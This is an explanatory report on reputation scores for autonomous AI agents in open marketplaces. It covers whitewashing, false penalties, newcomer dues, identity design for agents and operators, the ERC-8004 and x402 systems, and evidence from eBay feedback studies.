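# Reputation scores for autonomous AI agents: resisting whitewashing and false penalties

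## What a reputation score does, and the two ways it fails

A reputation score is a number that sums up how someone has behaved in past dealings, so that strangers can decide whether to deal with them. eBay and other online marketplaces have long given such scores to human sellers. AI agents, which here means AI systems that act and transact under their own identifiers, are starting to receive them too. These agents buy data, sell services and hire one another, often without a person reviewing the deal.

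Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) work through one such choice in *AgentReputation*. A job on an open marketplace calls for finding the security holes in a smart contract (a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain) that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. Agent β is newer, with 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. Human experts reviewed the audits. A buyer (quite possibly an agent itself) that knows neither bidder and ranks them on a single overall score will probably hire α. That is a poor choice, because skill at fixing bugs is weak evidence of skill at auditing.

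The *record* is the stored history of an identity's dealings and the feedback on them. The *score* is the number a formula computes from that record. In this example, the record contained the information the buyer needed, but the formula left it out of the score.

### The two jobs of a score

Buyers face two kinds of uncertainty, which the survey chapter *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* illustrates with Airbnb. A host may hide a known defect in the apartment, which economists call hidden information. Or the apartment may be fine but the host skimps on cleaning between guests, which is called hidden action, or moral hazard.

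A score addresses hidden information by helping counterparties (the people, firms or other agents that deal with an agent) tell good agents from bad ones. It addresses hidden action by giving the agent something to lose. Dellarocas, writing on online feedback mechanisms, points out that public ratings give traders a reason to behave well even in a deal they will never repeat, because others can see how it went.

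Some evidence suggests that reputation scores help more by deterring bad behavior than by driving out bad participants. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied eBay after reports on sellers became more accurate. They did not find that more sellers left, and concluded that the market improved mainly because sellers behaved better.

An agent's reputation is an asset of its *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and keeps its earnings. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital with two dimensions: how good the ratings are, and how much evidence supports them. Business rises with both and falls to zero if either is missing, so a score of 98 based on four ratings attracts less work than a 98 based on four thousand. An operator whose agent cheats loses that capital, and how much the loss hurts depends on how easily the operator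 can rebuild it.

### Whitewashing and false penalties

*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Where no authority issues identities, an agent can cheat and then present itself as a different agent next time (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). The score then no longer deters cheating. It also becomes less useful for telling honest agents from cheats, because a blank record may belong to an honest newcomer or to a cheat with a new identity.

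A *false penalty* is a lower score, suspension or fine imposed on an agent that did not misbehave. It can result from honest error. Chishti and colleagues note that expert reviewers disagree and that automated checking tools raise false alarms. It can also result from *bad-mouthing*, which means giving dishonest negative ratings to harm the agent rated. Competitors have an obvious motive to do this. False penalties also weaken deterrence, because agents gain less from behaving well when punishment depends little on their conduct.

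Permanent records, identities that are hard to obtain and heavy penalties discourage whitewashing, but they also make the effects of mistaken ratings severe and permanent. Shortening suspensions and soon disregarding old failures limits the harm from false penalties, though cheats benefit from this as much as wronged agents do. Heavy penalties can even cause whitewashing, because the worse the penalty under an old name, the more an operator gains by switching to a new one, even if the agent was honest and merely unlucky.

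Many markets rely on *newcomer dues*, the poorer terms every new identity must accept before counterparties trust it. Dues make starting over less attractive without requiring anyone to work out who is behind a new identity, but honest beginners must accept the same terms.

### What changes when the seller is software

Human sellers whitewash too, but an operator can copy an agent instantly. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes agents that generate their own cryptographic keys and so create identities at machine speed, without waiting for a certificate authority. Identities that are this easy to create also allow a *Sybil attack*, in which one controller uses many identities to gain influence, for example by rating itself. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average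 of nearly 90 agents each.

An operator can also replace the model behind an identifier, and the old model's record then carries over to the new one. A cheap, unreliable substitute can inherit a good record this way, and an agent can keep a bad record after its operator has fixed the fault. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for scoring contributors to open-source software, therefore calls for an identity layer that distinguishes the model family, the deployed version, the wrapper software around it and the operator. Without those distinctions, a trustworthy operator may take the blame for someone else's faulty wrapper.

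Most agent payments are also small. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 66 million of them over 157 days, from about 163,000 buyers to about 50,000 providers, and the median was one cent. Evidence can accumulate quickly at that volume, but nobody will pay to investigate a one-cent complaint. The paid evaluation services that the paper looked at can have minimums of around a dollar. A large number of payments also doesn't prove a large number of customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on one blockchain and found that about 85% were either fictitious or internal to a cluster of linked accounts.

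Finally, a sanction on an agent reaches its operator only if someone can link the two. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses binding an agent's identity to an accountable person or firm, perhaps through a trusted intermediary that keeps the name confidential. It acknowledges that such binding will not suit every use.

### ERC-8004 and x402

Much of the evidence on agent reputation comes from two open systems, one for identity and ratings and one for payment. The first, ERC-8004 (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that consists of three public registries. It was first drafted in August 2025 and went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators had registered more than 170,000 agents across three blockchains by mid-May.

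The *identity registry* gives each agent a numbered token, which has an owner. The token points to a registration file that lists what the agent does and where to reach it. The owner can edit the file or transfer the token, along with its record, to someone else. Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity from economic identity. The registry supplies only protocol identity, because the number persists but isn't tied to an accountable person. The number isn't tied to a particular model either, which one developer objected to in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread.

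The *reputation registry* holds the feedback. A client posts a number, tags that name what the number measures, and optionally a link to a file with details such as proof of payment. Clients can revoke their own entries, but the registry keeps those entries and flags them. Anyone can append a reply, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund. An agent's owner and authorised managers may not rate it. An earlier text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* also required the agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. That rule keeps out strangers with a grudge, but it also lets a cheating agent block bad ratings by withholding its signature. The deployed version that Xiong and colleagues studied does not require this permission. The registry has no official score, so each reader decides whose ratings to count and how to combine them. Xiong and colleagues found the resulting scores cheap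 to fake.

The *validation registry* records independent checks of the work itself. A validator might run the job again, or use secure hardware to confirm which code ran, and then post a verdict. Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of the registry by mid-May 2026.

x402 is a payment method, launched in May 2025 and named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, set out the steps:

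1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a page of data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and a payee.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached.
4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the authorisation and settles the payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar).
5. The server sends the data.

The buyer needs no account or card. Card fees would make very small purchases impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, and the fixed part alone is thirty times the price of a one-cent purchase. When the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the body that now governs x402, its 40 members included Visa, Mastercard and Google.

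In this sequence the buyer pays before the goods arrive, and no step checks their quality. A buyer of one-cent data therefore has little besides reputation to judge by. ERC-8004 does not cover payment, though a rating may cite an x402 receipt.

### From identity to recovery

Suppose an agent sells a client a faulty dataset. What happens next depends on a chain of design choices.

The first step is *identity*, which determines what the failure is recorded against. Recording it against this version of the agent has different effects from recording it against everything the operator runs. The next step is *feedback*, where the client may report the failure, stay silent or lie about it. *Aggregation* then turns the reports into a score, either by a plain average or by a scheme that gives trusted raters more weight. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to give praise more weight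 than criticism when they summarise the reports.

*Decay* makes older evidence count for less. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the new score is (1 − λ) times the old score plus λ times the latest feedback, with scores and feedback both on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.1, an agent at 0.95 that receives a zero drops to 0.855 and needs about ten perfect ratings to recover. A smaller λ reduces the drop but slows the recovery.

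A *penalty* follows when the score drops too far or someone proves misconduct. The agent may lose work, be suspended, or forfeit a *bond* (also called a stake), which is money it deposited as security against misconduct or a low score. *Recovery* is how the agent regains its standing under the same identity. The operator can always weigh recovery against starting afresh under a new identity. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent that keeps its identity retains the depth of its record but has a worse score, while starting afresh resets both.

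Buyers can also protect themselves with an *exposure limit*, which caps the value they entrust to an agent at a given score. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer agent that bases payment decisions directly on a global score may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk.

### An example market

The conflict between the two aims is easier to see with numbers. These are round figures chosen for illustration.

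| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of a period | 50 tasks |
| Failure rate, honest agent | 2% |
| Failure rate, cheating agent | 10% |
| Honest profit of an established agent | 1 per period |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per period |
| Newcomer dues | no earnings for 30 periods |
| Suspension | no earnings for 20 periods |

A discount factor of 0.99 means that a profit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.99 today. An established honest agent that earns 1 every period without interruption is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A new identity earns nothing for 30 periods and is worth 0.99³⁰ × 100, or about 74. An agent at the start of a 20-period suspension is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82.

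An operator whose agent is suspended loses 18 by waiting and 26 by taking a new name, so it does better to wait. If the suspension lasts longer than 30 periods, the operator will whitewash instead. A permanent ban also takes away only 26, rather than 100, if a new name is free apart from the dues. The market could double the dues to 60 periods, which would raise the loss from a ban to about 45, but every honest newcomer would then start out worth 55 instead of 74.

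False penalties happen by chance. An honest agent fails one task per period on average, and a cheating agent fails five. If each task fails independently, the honest agent will still fail three or more in about 8% of periods, and the cheating agent will fail two or fewer in about 11%. A rule that suspends any agent with three failures in a period would catch most cheating agents quickly. But it would also suspend an honest agent for 20 periods after every 13 or so periods of work on average, so the agent would spend more time suspended than working.

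## Identity and the cost of starting again under a new name

In the example market, an operator will abandon any agent whose suspension lasts longer than 30 periods, because a new name costs 30 periods of dues. A similar limit applies to every score-based penalty as long as operators can replace their names. Economists explained the reason long before AI agents existed.

### A community where names are free

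Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled an online community as a never-ending game whose players come and go. There are M players in each period. At the end of each period, a fraction α of them leave for reasons of their own and the same number of newcomers arrive, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. The game pairs players at random, and each one either cooperates or defects (cheats). Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the victim loses 1.

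Everyone can look up the full history of a partner's identifier. But before any period, a player can switch to a new identifier for free, and nobody can tell them from a real newcomer.

If names were permanent, full cooperation would be easy to sustain. Players could cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved in the last period, and defect for one period against anyone who didn't. A player who cheated would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next period, so cheating wouldn't be worthwhile unless the player was likely to leave before then.

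This arrangement fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. One remedy is for all players to defect forever after anyone defects once. In theory this deters everyone from cheating, but a single mistake or vandal would end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick therefore added a small probability that a player does the opposite of what they intended, and asked how much cooperation a large population could still sustain.

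The proposed solution relies on newcomer dues, in which veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A veteran tempted to cheat therefore has to consider that anyone who returns under a new name faces this treatment again.

How often must veterans collect dues for this to work? Suppose mistakes are rare and the population is large. Cheating gains 1. With probability 1 − α the cheat is still around in the next period, now as a newcomer. If the next partner is a veteran collecting dues, the cheat gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If the partner is another newcomer, the cheat has given up the chance to collect dues and gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. Newcomers are a share α of the population, so the average loss is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. If veterans collect dues in a fraction q of periods, cheating doesn't pay as long as

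q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

With α at 0.1, players stay ten periods on average and q must be at least about 0.58. Compared with full cooperation, the dues reduce the community's earnings by a fraction α/(2 − α), which is about 5% here.

### Why no other rule does much better

Requiring dues from real newcomers seems wasteful, since they have done nothing wrong. Waiving dues after any period in which nobody cheated would help in a small group, but in a large one somebody cheats in almost every period, so the waiver would almost never apply.

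Friedman and Resnick proved that when turnover is below 30% per period, mistakes are rare and the population is large, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than dues do. They showed that veterans must, on average, expect to earn enough more than newcomers to outweigh the gain from cheating once. Otherwise somebody would cheat and come back under a new name. Treating newcomers worse after periods with more cheating, in order to target this gap at cheats alone, would barely affect an individual cheat, because one extra defection hardly changes the total in a large population.

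The other idea is to create the gap with the least loss of joint earnings. Every defection destroys 1 unit of joint earnings, but a veteran's defection against a newcomer widens the gap the most, because it raises the veteran's earnings as well as lowering the newcomer's.

Some forms of dues benefit the people a newcomer trades with. New eBay sellers accept lower prices, and in the online trade in cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sends a card first. An agent that works at cost for 30 periods likewise benefits its customers, while one that sits idle for 30 periods benefits nobody. Friedman and Resnick concluded that starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is less efficient than transferring value from them to veterans. That conclusion may not fully apply to agent markets, because every encounter in their game has the same stakes. In a real market, small first jobs also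 limit what a newcomer can steal.

The game is a favourable case in one respect, because its players see an accurate history of everyone's actions. Friedman and Resnick did not examine how reliable user reports are.

### Whitewashing in file-sharing networks

The peer-to-peer networks of the early 2000s, in which users downloaded files from one another's computers, had the same problem. Many users took files and shared none. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) cites measurements of the Gnutella network, where such users were about 70% of the total in 2000 and 85% five years later. A network could punish them with slower service, but they could escape the punishment by rejoining under a new name.

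Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) found in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* that a penalty on everyone who joins works in many situations and hurts performance significantly only when turnover is high. The community's loss from newcomer dues also rises with turnover under the formula α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. The loss is about 0.5% when 1% leave and about 14% when a quarter do. It may well be high in agent markets, because operators can launch and retire agents in bulk and each new name owes dues.

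A high enough cost for a new name would make whitewashing unprofitable. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) compares two kinds of player. Tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers and then copy the partner's last move. Whitewashers always cheat and change names after every deal. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperator scores 5. With free names, a whitewasher among tit-for-tat players therefore scores 5 every round. Even if players trust strangers only some of the time, whitewashers still do better at any probability of trust above zero.

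Charging for names stops whitewashers from taking over if a name costs more than (5 − 3)/w, where w is the probability of another round. With w at 0.9, the threshold is about 2.2. At prices between 2.2 and 4, a cheat still gains by changing names but earns less than honest players do. Above 4, a cheat is better off keeping the old name. The price of a name therefore has to exceed the extra profit from cheating once, so no single price suits an agent market that handles both one-cent data purchases and audits of contracts that hold $10 million.

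Feldman and Chuang also studied players who share information about third parties. These players can beat whitewashers even when new names are free, but only if they trust strangers less than half the time, and that distrust makes everyone worse off once the whitewashers are gone. The threshold of one half assumes that half of the honest players start with a good image, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact number.

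In their survey, Feldman and Chuang mention a more flexible policy of treating strangers according to how recent strangers have behaved. When whitewashers are rare, this spares honest newcomers unnecessary dues. The policy couldn't last among purely calculating players, because lenient treatment of strangers would bring the whitewashers back. It should work better where most participants behave well without needing a threat.

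### The largest penalty a score can impose

The same reasoning gives a simple limit for agent markets. Let V be the value of an established agent to its operator, N the value of a new identity and C the cost of switching to one. After a penalty, the old identity is worth some smaller amount S. The operator keeps it only if

S ≥ N − C.

If S is lower than that, the operator leaves and has N − C instead. However harsh the penalty, then, the operator never loses more than

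V − N + C.

In the example market, V is 100 and N is about 74, so an agent can lose at most about 26 plus the reset cost from a score penalty. This holds even if buyers detect every act of cheating and never accuse an honest agent. If a new name is free and honest work brings in 1 per period, a single fraud that brings in 30 is therefore profitable. If buyers detect only half of all frauds, the expected loss falls to about 13.

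Gatta and colleagues point out that the reset cost can include lost access to customers and other obstacles to winning business again, as well as the price of registering an identity. In the example, a reset cost of 5 would raise the limit to 31, and an operator would then wait out a suspension of up to 36 periods rather than switch to a new identity.

The limit is lower for younger agents. An agent halfway through its dues is worth about 86, so its operator loses only 12 by starting again. On an agent's first day, the operator would lose only the reset cost. The score then gives the agent almost no reason to behave, and buyers have to protect themselves by entrusting it with little.

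The table compares the example market's rule, in the first row, with some ways to raise the limit.

| Rule | Largest penalty | Value of an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 periods of dues, free names | 26 | 74 |
| 60 periods of dues, free names | 45 | 55 |
| 30 periods of dues, each name costs 19 | 45 | 55 |
| 30 periods of dues, one name per operator for life | 100 | 74 |
| No dues, one name per operator for life | 100 | 100 |

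In the first three rows the two numbers add up to 100. As long as a returning cheat gets the same terms as a newcomer, any extra deterrence leaves the newcomer worse off. The last two rows avoid this because the operator can't get a second name. Some dues could still be useful there, since buyers also need time to find out which newcomers are competent, but they would no longer be needed to stop whitewashing.

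### Entry fees and once-only identifiers

Friedman and Resnick considered both fees and dues as ways of making names harder to replace. Unlike dues, fees destroy nothing, because somebody receives the money, and the community could even share it among existing players. But a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can shut out poor ones. In one of their examples, wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do, and α is 0.1. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating and has a 90% chance of needing a new name afterwards, so the fee must be at least 1/(0.01 × 0.9), or about 111, to deter that player. A poor player can expect to earn at most about 10 over a lifetime in the community and will not pay 111 to join.

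A registration fee high enough to stop a well-funded operator from repeatedly replacing its identities would shut out a student with one useful agent. A bond is fairer to honest operators because they get it back, but someone then has to judge whether misconduct has occurred.

The other remedy is what Friedman and Resnick call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one for a given "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of forums. Players don't have to use one, but others distrust anyone who turns up without it, so honest players have good reason to. Nobody needs to know who is behind the identifier. It works as follows:

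1. The player creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, which will serve as the pseudonym, and masks the public key with a random number.
2. The player signs the request with a key tied to their real identity and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has no pseudonym in this arena yet, and signs the masked key without seeing what is underneath.
4. The player removes the mask. The signature stays valid, and the player can show it to anyone.

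The intermediary knows the person has a pseudonym but not which one. It could guess by watching which pseudonym appears soon after a request, so cautious people wait a random length of time before using theirs.

An operator may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents, and software can copy itself, so issuing one identifier per agent would not limit how many names an operator could get. The once-only identifier has to belong to the operator, with the agents registered under it. This is harder to enforce when the operator is a company, because one person can own several. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that people avoid liability by setting up subsidiaries of subsidiaries. If an intermediary issued one identifier per company, an operator could get a new name by forming another company, so the intermediary would have to check who owns each one.

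The protocol above also makes it hard to replace lost keys safely, because the intermediary can't see which pseudonym it signed. When an operator reports a lost key and asks for another, the intermediary can't check whether the old record was good or bad. It must either permanently exclude honest operators who lose their keys or let any dishonest operator get a second pseudonym by claiming to have lost one.

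### Key, model or operator

A market also has to decide what each record describes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. Each identifier comes with information such as test results or past incidents. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the history of that aircraft and can also lead to records for the whole type. An incident record can likewise cover one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions.

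A reputation record is easiest to attach to a cryptographic key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key approved a message, but not which model did the work or who benefited. Chan and colleagues describe attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge one in another party's name or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. Existing security tools can counter all of these attacks, but an owner can still lend an ID willingly. The risk to the owner's reputation discourages lending only if that reputation has value. An operator can also escape a key's record by generating another key.

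*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a lasting combination of identity, memory and executable code. Under this definition, it remains the same agent even if the operator replaces the model, the server or the surrounding software. The scheme also sets out who may authorise a successor, so that two copies can't both act as the sole original. That would help a reputation system decide which copy may use the agent's record. But a user's sense of dealing with the same assistant isn't evidence of the quality of its work, which may change a great deal with a new model.

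A record of the specific model and configuration is more useful for predicting quality. In Chan and colleagues' basic scheme, a system's identifier changes when its underlying model changes. A fine-tuned version (one trained further) gets a new identifier linked to the old one. A saved session keeps its identifier when the user reopens it. If a session splits into two branches, each branch gets its own identifier, linked to the original.

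Without such links, version-level records would be very bad at deterring misconduct, because an operator could escape a bad record by changing a setting. They would also penalize honest operators, since one who updated an agent every 20 periods would never finish the 30 periods of dues in the example. Links solve much of this by letting buyers look up earlier versions, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users can avoid the links, for instance by manually copying an old session's inputs into a new one.

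The remaining option is to attach the record to the operator, which prevents the operator from escaping a penalty by launching a new agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent and to the agent's user, developer and deployer. Arbel and colleagues call the link to a responsible human "thin" identity and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers.

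They also argue that thin identity isn't enough. The human may be in another country or have no money, and even a careful operator can't foresee everything an agent will do. So they also want "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can give the AIs themselves incentives. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs running it would have reason to keep out others that might waste its resources or get it sued.

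This argument is theoretical and untested in a market, and it assumes that AI agents have long-term goals and respond sensibly when a penalty threatens their resources. A-corps have a more modest benefit for reputation scores, because a registered company with assets is harder to abandon than a key. If owners could cheaply form another A-corp and move the money across first, the penalty limit would apply again, and C would include the cost of incorporation.

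### One score for all of an operator's agents

Suppose an operator runs ten established agents, each worth 100. If each agent has a separate record, the operator can lose at most 26 plus the reset cost by cheating with one of them. If a penalty applies to all ten, the operator can lose up to 260 before restarting the whole fleet becomes the better option. Shared responsibility therefore deters large operators much more strongly, though it changes nothing for an operator with one agent.

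Averaging the ten records into one score makes cheating by one agent harder to detect. Together the agents do 500 tasks per period, and if all are honest they fail about 10. If one starts cheating, the expected total rises to 14. Chance commonly moves the total up or down by 3, so buyers might take several periods to notice the change. They would see it more easily on that agent's own record, with five failures instead of the usual one.

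The economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models groups whose members are judged partly by the group's reputation, because outsiders have imperfect information about each member's past. Distrust of a group can perpetuate itself, because members who gain little from behaving well behave badly and confirm the distrust. A bad period can damage a group's reputation long after the people responsible have left, so new members suffer for what earlier ones did.

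Group members in Tirole's theory make their own choices and bear only part of the damage they do to the group. An operator, by contrast, collects all the profits from its agents and can shut down any of them. It bears all the harm from a damaged shared score, so it has good reason to protect that score. The conflict of interest is much worse when unrelated operators share a score, as they would if a market gave the same rating to every agent built on the same model. An operator who cheated would keep the proceeds, while all the other users of the model would share the blame.

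If the score shared by an operator's agents is poor enough, even a new, honest agent gets little credit for good work, and the operator may still prefer to start again under another name.

A sensible compromise is to record the quality of work for each version of an agent, and proven misconduct against the operator. Buyers could then compare agents on relevant evidence, while a suspended operator couldn't evade the suspension by launching another agent. The market might also reduce the dues for new agents from reputable operators. That would reduce waste but give established operators an advantage over first-time ones, who would still owe full dues.

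### Privacy and open entry

Records that follow an operator everywhere also reveal a lot about them. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities can identify its user. The company running the agent may keep a database linking IDs to accounts, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. Services might also rank users by traits that merely correlate with fraud and unfairly refuse some of them. If someone steals or imitates an ID, its owner may face false accusations and lack the expertise to show what went wrong.

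Once-only pseudonyms reduce these risks, but Friedman and Resnick show that deciding how broad an arena should be still involves a choice between accountability and privacy. In a broad arena, a bad record follows its owner to more places, but activities that the owner may have good reason to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys, are also linked. Narrow arenas protect privacy better, but an operator banned from one can start again in another.

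If an operator uses a pseudonym that even the intermediary can't trace, a cheated buyer has nobody to sue, and the operator can lose only its reputation. If that isn't enough, someone has to hold the operator's real name and disclose it under agreed conditions. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that only government authorities might see a user's identification.

Identification requirements should probably rise with the stakes. Chan and colleagues see the strongest case for IDs for agents that make large financial transactions or contact people, but they recommend that services stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on use. In a market where data sells for one cent, a free key and some dues may be enough because there is so little to steal in each sale. An agent that handles $10 million should have a verified operator.

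A marketplace with an owner can impose such rules on everyone who joins. Reid and colleagues distinguish such settings from open environments, where agents meet through public infrastructure without a central authority, and they list standards for agent identity among the areas that still need work. Strict rules are especially likely to shut out people who run agents on their own computers. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. Such a service could give every agent a verifiable ID, but it would not stop whitewashing unless it also checked whether the applicant already had one.

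## Collecting feedback: what eBay and similar markets showed

Even when every agent's operator is known, someone has to report what the agents do. Reporting takes effort and mostly benefits strangers, so a buyer who cared only about money would leave it to others. Much of the evidence on what buyers actually do comes from eBay, where they normally pay before the goods arrive, as x402 clients do.

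### Ratings on eBay in 1999

*Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) examined 36,233 sales of items listed on eBay on a single day in February 1999. Buyers and sellers could rate each other positive, neutral or negative and add a line of text. eBay displayed a net score, the number of users who had rated someone positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. Buyers could seldom rely on their own past experience with a seller. In a separate sample of 1,000 sellers, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months.

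Buyers rated about 52% of their purchases, a high share for a task that earns them nothing. But 99.1% of those ratings were positive, 0.3% neutral and 0.6% negative. Resnick and Zeckhauser suspected that ordinary manners explain both the high response rate and the scarcity of complaints, since people say thank you after a good deal and often say nothing after a bad one.

The ratings still helped to predict trouble. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated the probability p that a sale would end in a neutral or negative rating from the seller's earlier record:

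ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.94 + 0.77 ln(problems + 1) − 0.51 ln(positives + 1)

"Problems" is the number of earlier neutral and negative ratings. A newcomer has a p of about 1.9%, a seller with 100 positive ratings and no problems has 0.18%, and one with 100 positives and three negatives has 0.53%. On eBay's net score the last two sellers looked almost the same, at 100 and 97, although the second was about three times as risky. A buyer who used the formula to skip the riskier half of the listings would have avoided more than four-fifths of the reported problems. The formula can't predict problems that buyers didn't report.

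### What a good record is worth

Sellers with better ratings may also write clearer listings or stock better goods, so their higher prices don't prove that ratings matter. To isolate the effect of reputation, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards who had a net score above 2,000. The dealer prepared 200 matched pairs of lots and listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the usual name and the other under one of seven new names. The dealer gave the same service under every name.

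In the 198 usable pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established name, although the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Some of the premium may have come from past customers. Previous buyers who had left feedback for the dealer made up 24% of the bidders on the established name's lots and 11% on the new names' lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

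This premium measures eBay's newcomer dues. A seller whose costs are 85% of the usual price would lose half the profit on each sale by starting again under a new name. The new names collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings during the twelve weeks, which did not measurably narrow the price gap. The dues look high compared with the risk. In the 1999 data, newcomers' chance of a reported problem was less than two percentage points above that of a well-rated veteran, so a 2% discount would have covered the extra risk even if every problem meant losing the whole price. Buyers may have exaggerated the risk, or rightly suspected that many problems go unreported.

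In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new names and gave each name one or two negative ratings. They then compared these names with new ones that had no negatives, using 35 matched pairs. The names with negatives sold 40% of their lots and the others sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the negatives had no measurable effect on price. The sample was small, but they suspected that most buyers looked only at the net score, which one or two negatives barely changed.

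Cabral and Hortacsu followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010) and found a much larger effect. On average, a seller's weekly sales grew by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% more quickly than the first but did much less damage. Sellers with poorer reputations were more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left.

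The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment held the seller's service constant, while Cabral and Hortacsu observed sellers who could change theirs. A seller who has already lost a perfect record may try less hard, which would reduce sales and bring more complaints even if buyers never noticed the first one. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller whom others have criticised, which Resnick and Zeckhauser called "stoning". If so, one unlucky failure would put an honest agent at greater risk of another bad rating. The way ratings are displayed also matters. Resnick and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabral and Hortacsu in which the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay started showing it beside the net score in 2003.

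### Retaliation

For years eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. If a buyer received a chipped plate and rated the seller negatively, the seller could rate the buyer negatively in return, even though the buyer had paid on time. This hurt buyers who also sold, because eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. The seller could also use the negative rating to bargain, since eBay would withdraw both ratings if both sides agreed.

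Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for this pattern in more than 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have left ratings in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. When both sides left a negative or neutral rating, the seller went second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who rated a buyer negatively did so a median of 0.8 days after receiving a negative rating and 3 days after receiving a positive one.

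Bolton and colleagues found that the correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did. This gap suggests that some sellers were retaliating, because if both sides were just unhappy about a bad deal, it shouldn't matter much who rated first.

Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but the threat of it probably affected many more buyers. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions, far more than the ratings suggest.

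Sellers could also discourage complaints by rating buyers positively first. In the 1999 data, buyers left a neutral or negative rating after 0.07% of sales when the seller had already praised them, and after 0.81% when a satisfied seller had waited for the buyer to rate first. Some of that gap may exist because sellers who rate promptly also communicate well.

### Blind and one-sided ratings

Stopping sellers from rating buyers is an obvious remedy, but it might leave a market with too few ratings. Many eBay sellers offered buyers a positive rating in return for one, which helped to get good deals recorded.

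Bolton and colleagues compared two changes to open ratings. The first makes ratings *blind*, so neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or the deadline has passed. The second keeps the open ratings and adds a *one-sided* rating, which buyers give sellers and sellers can't answer. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, had already switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. After the switch, the monthly correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and programmers received fewer ratings.

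Bolton and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 192 students to see how such changes affect the trade itself. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for one seller's good. The seller saw the price and then chose a quality from 0 to 100%. If a buyer paid 150 for a good worth 200 at full quality and the seller delivered half quality, the buyer would lose 50 and the seller would save 50. Payment was automatic, so buyers couldn't cheat and sellers had no honest reason to rate them negatively. Giving a rating cost 1 unit.

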